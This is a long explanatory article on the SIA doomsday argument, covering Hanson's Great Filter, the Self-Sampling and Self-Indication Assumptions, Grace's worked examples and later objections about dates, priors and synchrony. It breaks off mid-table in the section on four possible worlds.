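# The SIA doomsday argument: does our own existence show that the Great Filter lies ahead?

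## The Great Filter and two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The SIA doomsday argument is an argument in philosophy and probability theory about humanity's long-term future. Its conclusion is that most civilizations that reach humanity's present stage never spread visibly beyond their own star. It combines the absence of any visible alien civilization with the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a rule for reasoning from one's own existence. Both premises are older than the argument, which Katja Grace, then a student at the Australian National University, made in a March 2010 blog post, *SIA doomsday*.

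### Hanson's inference from an empty sky

Astronomers can see a vast number of stars, many of them billions of years old, but they have not found a civilization around any of them that spreads from star to star and rebuilds what it reaches. Writers call this the Great Silence, or the Fermi paradox. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) turned it into a claim about probability.

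Hanson observed that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and that a few individuals are enough to make the attempt even when the rest of the population has no interest. He expected the same of any technological civilization whose members still compete with one another. Some of its descendants would try to settle the nearby planets, later the stars, and eventually other galaxies. A million years, which is short compared with the age of the universe, would be ample time for this expansion to begin. The settlers would also leave traces, since they might surround a star with solar collectors, which would change its light, or take whole stars apart for material. Yet physicists explain the planets, stars and galaxies around us very well as dead matter, and Jupiter has not been taken apart. Hanson thought telescopes would have detected every such expansion, though that is a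 question for astronomers. He inferred that no expanding civilization has arisen close enough to have reached us or become visible to us by now.

If so, something makes the path from dead matter to an expanding civilization extremely hard to complete. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for everything that makes it improbable for lifeless matter around a star to give rise to a visible, expanding civilization. He listed nine stages on the path, and said that the list was incomplete:

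1. the right star system
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multi-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present state
9. a colonization explosion

The list is still in use: *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) takes the nine stages as its starting point.

Stage eight, our own stage, divides the Great Filter in two. A civilization is at our stage if it is technological, has not yet expanded beyond its star, and sees no other civilizations. The early filter is the part of the Great Filter before our stage, and the late filter is the part after it. The late filter would include extinction, but also a permanent inability to expand beyond the star or a permanent decision not to.

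Biologists have plausible accounts of how each past step could have happened without great luck, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how humanity's descendants could reach the stars. If both were right, we would expect to see a sky full of activity. But we see none, so Hanson argued that at least one of them must be badly wrong. The easier the past steps were, the less likely humanity is to complete the remaining one. Hanson therefore thought the discovery of extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news, though valuable to have. He guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological steps, which he thought people understand least.

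### Why the filter's size is a matter of powers of ten

To state the inference precisely, let p be the chance that a star yields a civilization at our stage, and q the chance that such a civilization then expands visibly, both averaged over stars. Let N be the number of stars whose expanding civilizations we would see. N is smaller than the number of stars in the sky, because we could not yet see an expansion that began last century around a distant star.

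We should then expect to see N × p × q expanding civilizations. If this product were ten, and what happens at one star had no effect on the others, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence that N × p × q is not much more than one, and so that p × q is not much more than 1/N.

Hanson put N at a billion trillion stars (10²¹) in the body of his essay and at about 10²² in its appendix. This report uses a more cautious round figure of 10²⁰. With that figure, p × q can be at most about 1 in 10²⁰, so the whole filter is at least twenty powers of ten.

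Powers of ten are a convenient unit because the chances of successive steps multiply, so their powers of ten add. A step with a chance of 1 in 1,000 contributes three powers, and a step with a chance of 1 in 100 contributes two. Hanson listed nine difficult biological steps, then added two more requirements, the right sort of planet at the beginning and humanity not destroying itself at the end. If about one case in a hundred gets through each of the eleven, they contribute twenty-two powers of ten in total, enough for his larger count of stars.

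A small share of the filter on this scale can still be alarming. If the filter is twenty powers of ten and a tenth of it lies ahead, that tenth is two powers of ten, so humanity's chance of ever starting a visible expansion is about 1 in 100.

| Part of a twenty-power filter that is late | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10²⁰ | close to 1 |
| One tenth | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100 |
| One half | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
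| All | close to 1 | 1 in 10²⁰ |

In a September 1996 mailing-list message, Hanson called the scenario in the last row "a truly terrifying prospect" for anyone who hoped to see humanity expand.

The product of p and q is the same in every row of the table, so we would expect to see the same empty sky in each case. We can learn how large the filter is by looking at the stars, but we need independent information about p or q to learn how much of it is late.

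The obvious candidate is the fact that a civilization arose here, but this alone does not show that p isn't very small. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) explains in *Anthropic Bias*, however rare intelligent life may be, those who ask the question will always find that it arose on their own planet (or the planet their ancestors came from). As long as intelligent life was bound to arise somewhere, its presence on Earth fits a tiny p as well as a large one. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, since somebody had to exist in order to collect the data. Whether your existence carries any further information depends on which anthropic principle you adopt. Here, an anthropic principle is any rule for drawing conclusions from the fact that you exist as the observer you are.

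### SSA and SIA in one coin toss

Two such rules dominate the literature, and Bostrom gave both of them their standard formulations.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the observers in your reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. To apply it, you weight each possible world by the fraction of its reference class who could be you.

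The Self-Indication Assumption is the rule that, other things being equal, your existence should lead you to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. To apply it, you weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be you, given all you know. *Better and worse ways of stating SIA* quotes a similar wording by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which you update in proportion to the number of people "in your epistemic situation".

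A thought experiment called God's coin toss shows the difference. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, by the physicist Ken Olum (2000), takes it from earlier work. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or contact anyone else. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and ask how the coin landed. Then you see from the door that your room is one of the first ten.

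| | SSA: weights for heads and tails | SSA: chance of heads | SIA: weights for heads and tails | SIA: chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before you see the number | 10/10 and 1,000/1,000 | 1/2 | 10 and 1,000 | about 0.01 |
| After you see it | 10/10 and 10/1,000 | about 0.99 | 10 and 10 | 1/2 |

Under both rules, learning your room number shifts the odds a hundredfold towards heads. The rules differ on the odds before you learn it. Under SSA, waking up is no evidence about the coin, so the room number moves you from even odds to near certainty of heads. Under SIA, waking up is already strong evidence for tails, and the room number brings the odds back to even.

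Olum traces the dispute to how each side treats people who might have existed but do not. If God created both groups without tossing a coin, everyone would agree that you are probably in the larger one before you see your number, and equally likely to be in either afterwards. A supporter of SIA treats two possible groups like two actual ones. Olum then replaces God with an experimenter who has a very large pool of volunteers. If she fills the rooms by drawing names at random, a volunteer who finds himself in a room should suspect that the coin landed tails, because a draw of a thousand names was a hundred times as likely to include him. If she guaranteed him a place however the coin landed, he learns nothing from being there. The random draw gives the SIA answers, and the guaranteed place gives the SSA answers. Olum held that real existence resembles the random draw, since nobody was guaranteed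 to exist.

In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković saw no reason why merely reflecting that one exists should favour hypotheses that posit more observers. They also argued against SIA with the example of a "presumptuous philosopher" who uses it to overrule physicists before they have run their experiment.

SSA is awkward too, because its answers depend on the reference class. Olum changes the coin toss so that tails produces ten humans in the first ten rooms and 990 chimpanzees in the rest. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees belong to the reference class, the SSA weights are 10/10 for heads and 10/1,000 for tails, so heads is almost certain. If they do not, the weights are equal and the chance of heads is 1/2. To find the chance of heads, you would have to settle a question about the minds of chimpanzees, even though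 you already know you are not one. Bostrom excludes rocks and bacteria from the reference class but leaves the borderline cases open at this point in his book.

Under SIA, the answer is 1/2 whether or not the reference class includes chimpanzees, because there are ten humans who could be you on heads and ten on tails. *In SIA, reference classes (almost) don't matter* argues more generally that you need only weight each universe by the expected number of exact subjective copies of you, and that a wider class makes no difference once you account for which member you are.

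### The classic doomsday argument, and how SIA cancels it

SSA became controversial largely because of the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed. In Olum's version, which uses round numbers, about 60 billion people have been born so far, and humanity either dies out soon, after 200 billion births in total, or lasts much longer and reaches 200 trillion. If you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, your chance of having your particular place in the order of births is 1 in 200 billion if humanity is short-lived and 1 in 200 trillion if it is long-lived. Your birth rank therefore favours an early end by a factor of a thousand. Someone who started with even odds should now be 99.9 percent sure of an early end, and someone who started at 1 percent should now be about 91 percent sure.

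Hanson was careful to keep his own argument separate from this reasoning, which does not concern aliens or the difficulty of past evolutionary steps. He thought the doomsday argument depended much more on auxiliary assumptions than the inference to a large filter did.

The choice of reference class is one of those assumptions. In *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, Hanson (1998) constructed four miniature histories of a world containing some mix of rock, monkeys, humans and posthumans. In one of them, humans appear and quickly die out. A human who lives in the middle period and gives the four histories equal prior weight can exclude only the one without humans, so the chance of quick extinction is 1/3. Adding the doomsday reasoning raises that chance to 60 percent if the reference class contains only humans. If the class also includes monkeys and posthumans, the chance is 32 percent, so the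 increase disappears.

SIA removes the shift without any such choice. It multiplies the prior odds of each possibility by the number of people who would exist, which is the number that the doomsday argument divides by:

short-lived: 200 billion × 1/(200 billion) = 1; long-lived: 200 trillion × 1/(200 trillion) = 1.

The two weights are equal, so the chance of an early end is the same as it was before anyone considered birth ranks. This result also follows directly from the definition. Exactly one human has your birth rank whether humanity is short-lived or long-lived, so the number of people who could be you is the same in both cases. According to Bostrom and Ćirković, Dennis Dieks was the first to make this argument, in 1992, and Kopf, Krtous and Page first showed that the cancellation is exact.

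Hanson gives an everyday version of the first half of the calculation. A touring musician wakes in a hotel room with no memory of who he is, and wonders whether he has a lasting career or only one hit. Only a quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but they spend three times as many days in hotels on tour. They therefore account for half of all musician-days in hotels, so he should put his chance of a lasting career at one half. In the same way, a person who had forgotten their place in history should be more hopeful than usual about how long humanity lasts. If they then learned that they were born early, they would return to the usual estimate.

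This cancellation is a large part of why many people thought SIA was the safe choice. Anyone who found the doomsday conclusion unbelievable could adopt SIA and go back to estimating the risks of war, disease and asteroids in the normal way. Even Bostrom, who rejects SIA, granted that its apparent ability to block the doomsday argument was possibly the strongest point in its favour. Hanson was among those who used SIA in this way. In a March 2010 post, *Very Bad News*, he recalled that he had embraced self-indication in the 1990s and that it "blocks the usual doomsday argument". He wrote the post because Grace had just shown him that the same rule points towards doom once there is a Great Filter to locate, and he reported that he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival.

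## The argument that the filter is ahead, stated and computed

### Grace's premises and her three worlds

Grace published her post on 23 March 2010. Its argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The space around us looks dead, so any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of leading to an expanding civilization. The Great Filter therefore has a minimum size.
2. We do not know where on the path the filter lies, and we should give some probability to each of several positions.
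3. Because the whole filter has a minimum size, a weaker early filter must go with a stronger late filter.
4. A weaker early filter lets more planets reach our stage, so a world with a weak early filter contains more observers in our position.
5. SIA is correct, so we should weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be us.

The conclusion is that we are much more likely to live in a world where most of the filter is late than in one where most of it is early.

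Hanson had already argued for the first three premises in 1998. Grace added SIA to them and concluded, "Our bright future is an illusion; we await filtering." She thought this held even if the steps behind us look about as hard as the steps ahead.

Her post makes the case with a diagram of three possible worlds. Each world has three planets, and life has three stages, of which ours is the middle. A planet starts at the bottom and moves up until it meets the filter. In every world exactly one planet reaches the top stage. Grace drew the diagram this way because we see nobody out there but have no reason to think expansion is impossible. The worlds differ only in where the other two planets stop. Hanson described the three positions of the filter as before any life, before intelligent life and before space colonization. The first two are early filters.

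| Position of the filter | Planets that reach the bottom, middle and top stages | Total population | Population of the middle stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any life | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Before intelligent life | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Before space colonization | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 3 |

Grace starts with the three worlds equally likely. She first applies SIA by multiplying each world's probability by its total population, which gives ratios of 3 : 5 : 7. She then accounts for our being in the middle stage, which contains one third of the population in the first world, one fifth in the second and three sevenths in the third. Multiplying by these fractions gives 1 : 1 : 3, so the chance of a late filter rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

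The shift looks modest because the example has only three planets. Grace pointed out that with a realistic number of planets, the 3 would be enormous and each 1 would stay tiny by comparison. She also said that the filter need not be a single step. She used one for simplicity, and the argument works the same way if several steps share the difficulty.

In *Very Bad News*, Hanson took the two steps in the opposite order. You first learn that you are somewhere in the middle row of the diagram, then count the occupied boxes in that row. Three of the five are in the world with the late filter. The order doesn't matter because each step is a multiplication. Hanson reported that he was now far more eager to improve humanity's refuges, places where some people could survive a disaster that killed everyone else.

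Refuges are meant to protect against extinction, but the argument concludes only that most civilizations at our stage fail to expand, and a civilization can survive without expanding. Hanson set out the alternatives later that year in *Beware future filters*. If even a tenth of the filter is late, he wrote, then either humanity is more than 99 percent likely to keep would-be colonists from leaving forever, or it has poor odds of surviving long enough to face that choice. The word "doomsday" fits the second possibility much better than the first.

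### Two worlds with a thousand planets

A larger example, with two possible worlds of 1,000 planets each, shows how strong the shift can be. The planets are so far apart that nobody on one can see what happens on the others. In the early-filter world, one planet reaches our stage, and its civilization goes on to expand. In the late-filter world, all 1,000 planets reach our stage, but only one civilization goes on to expand. Someone who counted only the expanding civilizations could not tell the two worlds apart.

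Suppose you live in a civilization at our stage and know nothing else about which world you are in. Suppose also that the two worlds are equally likely beforehand and that every civilization at our stage has the same number of members. The SIA weights are then 1/2 × 1 for the early filter and 1/2 × 1,000 for the late filter, so the odds of a late filter are 1,000 to 1, or 99.9 percent. If you initially gave the late-filter world a 1 percent chance, you would end at about 91 percent. You would have to start below about 0.1 percent to end below 50 percent.

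Your civilization's chance of expanding falls just as sharply. Before applying SIA, you would average a certainty of expansion in one world with a chance of 1 in 1,000 in the other, and get about 50 percent. After applying it, you get about 0.2 percent. Counting gives the same answer, because the two worlds together contain 1,001 civilizations at our stage and only two of them expand.

However, the count treats merely possible civilizations like actual ones, the step that Olum defended and Bostrom rejects. If you reject it too, the 1,000 civilizations in the late-filter world are no reason to think that you live there.

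The example also shows why SIA does not cancel this shift, although it does cancel the classic doomsday argument. As Grace explained in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, applying SIA is the same as applying SSA and then multiplying each possible world's probability by its total population. In the classic argument the two operations cancel exactly, because every possible world contains one person with your birth rank.

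In the filter case, the number of people in your own position differs between worlds. Suppose an expanding civilization has a million times as many members as a civilization at our stage, and count in units of one civilization at our stage. The calculation is then:

early filter: 1/1,000,001 × 1,000,001 = 1; late filter: 1,000/1,001,000 × 1,001,000 = 1,000.

The vast population of the expanding civilization drops out of the calculation, as the long future of humanity did in the classic argument, but the thousandfold difference at our stage remains. We know roughly how many humans were born before us, but we don't know how many other planets have civilizations like ours, and SIA changes the probabilities we assign to that second number.

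### The weight of a possible world

In the example nobody could see any other planet. Real astronomers can see a great many stars, and a full calculation has to take account of the fact that they see no expanding civilization around any of them. With p, q and N as before, the weight of a possible world is

weight = prior × N·p × exp(−N·p·q).

The prior is the probability you give to that combination of p and q before you consider your own existence or the empty sky. It should reflect your views on the biology of the past steps and the hazards of the future ones.

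SIA contributes the factor N·p, the expected number of civilizations at our stage among N stars. Under SIA, we strictly count observers in the whole universe. But if every world has the same number of stars, and the average civilization at our stage has the same population in every world, the number of observers who could be you is proportional to p. Any constant multiplier cancels when we compare two worlds.

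The exponential is the probability that no star produces a visible expansion. A single star fails to produce one with probability 1 − p·q. If the stars are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p·q)ᴺ, which is very close to exp(−N·p·q) when p·q is small. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, represented the Great Silence in the same way, but used N for the number of potentially life-supporting planets, which they thought might be around 10²².

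SIA and the empty sky shift the estimate of p in opposite directions. The table shows the result as p increases with q fixed.

| Visible expansions we should expect (N·p·q) | Chance of an empty sky | Relative weight after SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10⁴³ | effectively zero |

The weight rises in proportion to p until we should expect about one visible expansion, then falls sharply. Suppose N is 10²⁰. If q is 1 in 100, the weight peaks at p = 10⁻¹⁸. If q is 1 in 10¹⁰, it peaks at p = 10⁻¹⁰, and the peak is a hundred million times as high. Both worlds have a 37 percent chance of no visible expansion, but the second has a hundred million times as many civilizations at our stage.

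*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out that SIA favours a crowded universe, which seems to contradict the Great Silence. It infers that supporters of SIA need something that suppresses observers, such as civilizations that destroy or pre-empt others. A late filter resolves the tension differently, because the universe can be crowded with civilizations at our stage as long as hardly any of them become visible.

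The formula has no dates in it, and Stuart Armstrong objected in *SIA won't doom you* that every argument about the filter depends on time. It also leaves out observers whom an advanced civilization might simulate. But it is simple enough to show how much each assumption affects the result.

### What happens when the total filter is fixed

Xu works through an example in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, before arguing that simulated observers overturn the conclusion. Suppose we know that p × q is exactly 10⁻¹⁰ but have no idea how the filter divides between past and future. A natural way to represent this ignorance is a log-uniform prior on p, which gives each of the ten factor-of-ten ranges between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 a probability of 10 percent.

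The chance of an empty sky depends only on N and the product p × q, so it is the same for all of these worlds, and only the SIA factor changes their relative probabilities. A log-uniform prior has a density proportional to 1/p, and SIA multiplies that density by p. After the update, p is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, with about a 90% chance of being above 0.1.

| p | q | Probability before SIA | Probability after SIA |
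|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 9% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 0.9% |
| below 0.001 | above 10⁻⁷ | 70% | 0.1% |

The chance that p exceeds 0.1 rises from 10 percent to about 90 percent. If p is that high, more than one star in ten produces a civilization at our stage, and fewer than one in a billion of those civilizations ever expands. The chance that at least half of the filter, measured in powers of ten, is late rises from 50 percent to 99.999 percent.

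The figure of one star in ten is startling. It comes entirely from the prior and the counting rule, not from any study of the origin of life, the evolution of complex cells or the rise of intelligence. A critic of SIA can reasonably cite the figure as a reason to distrust the rule.

### Letting the size of the filter vary

In practice we know only a minimum size for the filter, so p and q can vary separately. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, worked out this case for a model in which some civilizations spread from galaxy to galaxy. Their exponential factor differs slightly from the one above. It is the share of space that expanding civilizations have not yet occupied, because a civilization like ours could only have arisen there. The mathematics for q is otherwise much the same.

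They gave the rate at which civilizations at our stage appear a log-uniform prior, on the ground that we are uncertain about it over a huge number of orders of magnitude. To see what follows in our notation, take a fixed value of q and add up the weights over all values of p. The 1/p in the prior cancels the p from SIA, which leaves N × exp(−N·p·q) to add up between 0 and 1. The total is

(1 − exp(−N·q)) / q,

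and this is almost exactly 1/q unless q is as small as 1/N. SIA and the empty sky together therefore divide your prior probability for each value of q by q itself. A world in which 1 civilization in 1,000 expands gains 500 times as much as a world in which half of them do. If you began with even odds between those two possibilities, you should end 99.8 percent confident of the lower one.

N does not appear in the answer, but it still determines where the boost stops. Once q falls below about 1/N, the sky would probably be empty even if every star had a civilization at our stage, so lowering q further doesn't allow for any more of them.

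The rule has a large effect even on a prior that seems optimistic. If you think every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely, you give a 90 percent chance to q being above 0.1 and only about a 1 in 10 billion chance to its being below 10⁻¹⁰. Each power of ten has a tenth of the prior probability of the one above it, but dividing by q gives it ten times the weight, so the two effects cancel. With N at 10²⁰, each of the twenty powers of ten ends up with about 5 percent of the probability. The chance that q exceeds 0.1 falls from 90 percent to 5 percent, and the average value of q, which is your estimate of humanity's chance of expanding, falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent.

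Olson and Ord show that the argument can raise the estimated risk of extinction even when there are also benign reasons for staying at home. They split q into separate chances, such as the chance of surviving until the technology for expansion is available and the chance of choosing to expand after that. If the two are independent in your prior, the same rule applies to each, and you divide by each chance separately.

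For example, suppose you think a civilization at our stage is equally likely to have a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of surviving, so your overall estimate is 50 percent. Dividing the probability of each figure by the chance of survival it gives moves the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favour of the 10 percent figure, and your overall estimate drops to 18 percent. The rule applies only to challenges that every civilization at our stage must face. A danger peculiar to Earth would not explain why nobody else has expanded, so the rule does not raise its probability.

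If humanity did begin to expand, you would return to your original estimate, because the probability of expanding given q is q, and multiplying by it cancels the division by q. The same happens with the thousand planets, where each world contains one expanding civilization, so a member of it should give the two worlds even odds. Olson and Ord remark that the good news would come too late to guide humanity's own future.

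### Testing a prior of one in a billion

Grace made a much stronger claim in 2010, which Xu quotes. She said that if you thought there was a one in a billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and otherwise believed that the late filter is one power of ten or less, then after applying SIA you would be "fairly confident in the large future filter".

Whether she was right depends on the size of the whole filter. If the total is 10⁻²² and half of its powers of ten are late, p is 10⁻¹¹. If only one power of ten is late, p is 10⁻²¹. The first world has ten billion times as many civilizations at our stage as the second, so SIA multiplies its odds by ten billion. Prior odds of one to a billion then become 10 to 1 in favour of the large late filter, or about 91 percent, which fits her description.

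If the total is 10⁻²⁰, the two values of p are 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁹, so SIA multiplies the odds by one billion. This exactly offsets the prior and leaves the odds even.

| Total filter | p if half is late | p if one power of ten is late | Factor from SIA | Final odds for the large late filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁴ | 1 to 100,000 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁹ | even |
| 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻²¹ | 10¹⁰ | 10 to 1 |
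| 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²³ | 10¹¹ | 100 to 1 |

These figures put all the remaining prior on a late filter of exactly one power of ten, which is the least favourable case for Grace within her own assumptions. If you spread that prior evenly between no late filter and one power of ten, the worlds with a late filter in that range contain fewer civilizations at our stage on average, and the final odds improve to about 2.6 to 1 for a total of 10⁻²⁰ and 26 to 1 for 10⁻²². Her claim is therefore sound if we can count 10²² stars, and somewhat overstated if we can count only 10²⁰.

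### Which premises carry the weight

The argument depends almost entirely on SIA. Without it, the weight of a world is its prior multiplied by the chance of an empty sky, and an empty sky is surprisingly weak evidence about q. Let N be 10²⁰, and let p be log-uniform between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1, the range Verendel and Häggström chose for the unknown chances in their log-uniform prior. If nearly every civilization at our stage expands, the sky will probably be empty as long as p is below about 10⁻²⁰, which has a prior chance of 80 percent. If only 1 in 1,000 expands, p can be as high as about 10⁻¹⁷, which raises the chance to 83 percent. Seeing no one therefore favours the lower value of q by 83 to 80, compared with 1,000 to 1 under SIA.

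Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord reached a similar conclusion about the empty sky in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Given scientists' uncertainty about the past steps, they found it not at all unlikely in advance that we would be alone in the observable universe, and they concluded that pessimism about human survival based on the Fermi paradox is unfounded. Ord and a co-author also derived the division by q. The two results are compatible because only the division by q assumes SIA.

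Verendel and Häggström followed Bostrom in not counting our own existence as evidence about p, but said the question was still unsettled. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) turned the step from a log-uniform to a uniform distribution into an objection. They considered a rule that Neal (2006) proposed in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. The rule weights each world by the chance that somebody in it has exactly your memories, and it usually agrees with SIA.

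Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman named Alice who has spent her whole life in a cell and has never seen the sky. She starts with a log-uniform prior for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Under Neal's rule, she becomes 99.9 percent sure that this chance is above 1 in 1,000, merely because she exists. Brewer and colleagues regard this as another case of the presumptuous philosopher. When they add a second factor, for the chance that Alice is the one picked out from all the observers who exist, her confidence disappears. Her existence then shows only that the universe was likely to contain at least one observer somewhere. On that view, her existence barely favors a high chance of life over a moderate one, so the SIA doomsday argument lacks its first step.

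This disagreement is about a principle, and astronomical observations will not settle it directly. In her undergraduate thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) tried to make the conclusion less dependent on SIA by arguing that rival principles also imply a higher risk, though one of them does so only under some assumptions.

A total filter of twenty powers of ten assumes that we would notice expanding civilizations in other galaxies. Olson and Ord describe Grace's original argument as being about a Milky Way packed with civilizations at our stage. Our galaxy has roughly 10¹¹ stars. If those were the only stars we could rule out, the total filter would be about eleven powers of ten, and SIA would favour an even split over a late filter of one power by a factor of about 30,000. That is more than enough to overcome ordinary doubt, but it would raise a prior of one in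 a billion only to about 1 in 30,000.

Finally, the argument works only if we start with some credence in a large late filter, because SIA can only multiply an existing probability. If you are certain that at least 1 civilization in 10 expands, you will still be certain of it afterwards. Grace's example shows that the necessary credence is small, but it is not obvious that we should grant even that much. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord note that a mechanism that destroyed 99 percent of civilizations would do little to explain the empty sky. A late filter of ten powers of ten would have to stop all but one in ten billion, across species with different biology, history and politics. Someone might reasonably object that nothing we know of is that reliable. But to resist the argument with a total filter of 10⁻²⁰, they would have to be more than 99.9999999 percent sure that no such late filter exists,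 and people are seldom justified in being that confident about the future of civilizations they have never seen.

Hanson accepted Grace's argument, but eight months later he wrote in *Beware future filters* that he still thought it most likely that almost all of the filter is in our past, perhaps at the origin of life. He counted her result as one of several ways to estimate the danger, and added that he was "not willing to bet our future" on his guess about the past.

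## Objections about dates, priors and infinite universes

Armstrong endorsed Grace's argument when she first explained it to him, because he could see no flaw in it, but he took this back in *SIA won't doom you*. He still accepted SIA. He objected that her diagram has stages but no dates, although we know roughly how old our galaxy is and how long ago the Big Bang happened.

### Counting only the civilizations that exist now

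Armstrong imagined two civilizations to show why dates matter. One reaches our stage only 2,000 years after its galaxy formed and sees no aliens. It has no reason to suspect a filter, because it is probably the first. The other evolves just as quickly, but a trillion years into its galaxy's life, and also sees no aliens. It has overwhelming evidence of a filter. We know we are in neither position, so Armstrong held that SIA should count only civilizations that reach our stage at about the same time as we do.

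Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, defend a principle close to SIA that has the same consequence. They count observers at single instants, and only those who share all your beliefs at that moment. Your beliefs include one about the age of the universe, so observers who believe they live at a very different date do not count.

Armstrong said that with this restriction, the argument needs three steps. First, SIA implies that there are many civilizations at our stage now. Second, we need a distribution over possible universes under which many civilizations at our stage now implies that there were many earlier. Third, we can then conclude that the earlier ones failed to expand, and that the filter lies ahead of us too.

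Armstrong thought the second step was the weak one. He imagined a galaxy where life takes several billion years to start anywhere but nothing filters it after that, and which has just filled with civilizations at roughly our level. None of them has had time to expand, so each sees an empty sky. Armstrong agreed that such a galaxy is very unlikely, but SIA raises its probability, and its inhabitants face no late filter.

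Grace replied in the comments that SIA only has to provide evidence about the present and the past, because if we can work out where the filter has been, it probably hasn't just moved. A later commenter argued that we should surely give a high prior probability to universes in which the density of civilizations does not rise sharply just before our own time. In those universes, if there are many civilizations now, there were also many a million years ago, and none of them expanded.

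Armstrong had asked for a model in which civilizations appear at different times and SIA counts only those at our date. Olson and Ord derived the division by q from such a model. Its civilizations appear at a rate that follows the formation of Earth-like planets, with a delay of several billion years for evolution, and SIA counts only those that arise 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. The date affects how much opportunity earlier civilizations have had to reach us, but by the same factor for every value of q. That factor cancels, so the result holds for any date.

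The cancellation requires a very wide prior for the rate at which civilizations appear. In a cube of space a billion light-years on a side, the prior must range from well below one civilization per trillion years to well above ten thousand per billion years. The cancellation also assumes that the rate changes smoothly over time, which Armstrong disputed. Olson and Ord therefore show that dates alone do not defeat the doomsday argument, but their model does not cover the galaxy Armstrong described.

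### How unlikely must a simultaneous start be?

SIA favours a simultaneous start as strongly as it favours the largest late filters, so calling such a start a coincidence is not enough to dismiss it. For example, there could be two worlds in which every star produces one civilization at our stage. In the first, the civilizations reach that stage over five billion years, and only 1 in 10²⁰ expands. In the second, they all reach it within the same million years, and nothing prevents them from expanding.

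In the second world, something must synchronize the arrivals to within a million years. The chance that this window includes the present is about 1 in 5,000, but SIA cancels that factor. If all the arrivals fall within one five-thousandth of the time, there are 5,000 times as many civilizations at our stage during the window. So we only need to compare the prior probability of such tight synchrony with that of a late filter of twenty orders of magnitude.

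Synchrony does even better against a more moderate late filter. Suppose you give a 10 percent chance to a filter of twenty powers of ten, divided evenly between past and future, and a one-in-a-million chance to the synchronized world. The synchronized world has ten billion times as many civilizations at our stage, so you should favour it by about 100,000 to 1.

A defender of Grace's argument therefore needs an extremely low prior for synchrony. This is easy to justify if civilizations arrive independently, because the chance that nine others would all arrive in the same million-year window as us is then less than 1 in 10³³. But a common cause might have held everyone back and then stopped, which would make synchrony more likely.

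*An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* proposes a model in which each gamma-ray burst, an extremely energetic explosion, resets to zero the time available for intelligence to arise in its galaxy. When the typical gap between bursts becomes about as long as the time intelligence needs to evolve, civilizations can suddenly appear all over the galaxy. The model puts the gap at about 200 million years. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), which attributes the proposal to Annis, describes the bursts as resetting and resynchronizing the "clocks" of life throughout the habitable part of the galaxy.

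On this view, the bursts are an early filter that has recently weakened. Someone who holds it can accept SIA, expect a galaxy full of civilizations at our stage, and still be optimistic about the future.

But the synchrony is probably too loose to explain why we see no other civilizations. The proposal tries to explain why nobody is *here*, and it assumes that settling the galaxy takes about 100 million years. Light crosses the galaxy in roughly 100,000 years, so we would see an expansion much sooner than that. If thousands of civilizations arose at times scattered over 100 million years, many of them should be tens of millions of years ahead of us, and some of their work should be visible. A burst also affects only its own galaxy, so explaining the silence in other galaxies would require a cause that they all share.

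Armstrong's first objection would therefore remove the pessimistic conclusion entirely if we had reason to expect a sufficiently sudden start. The known candidate isn't sudden enough. However, the argument depends on every possible cause of synchrony being less likely than a late filter that stops all but a tiny fraction of civilizations, and nobody has shown this.

### Four worlds in which SIA changes nothing

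Armstrong's second objection does not involve time. He described four possible worlds, whose structure Grace clarified in reply. In worlds X and Y, an early filter stops half of the planets before they reach our stage. In worlds A and B, every planet reaches our stage, and Grace treats these as the worlds with a late filter.

| World | Filter | Planets | Civilizations at our stage | Prior | After SIA |
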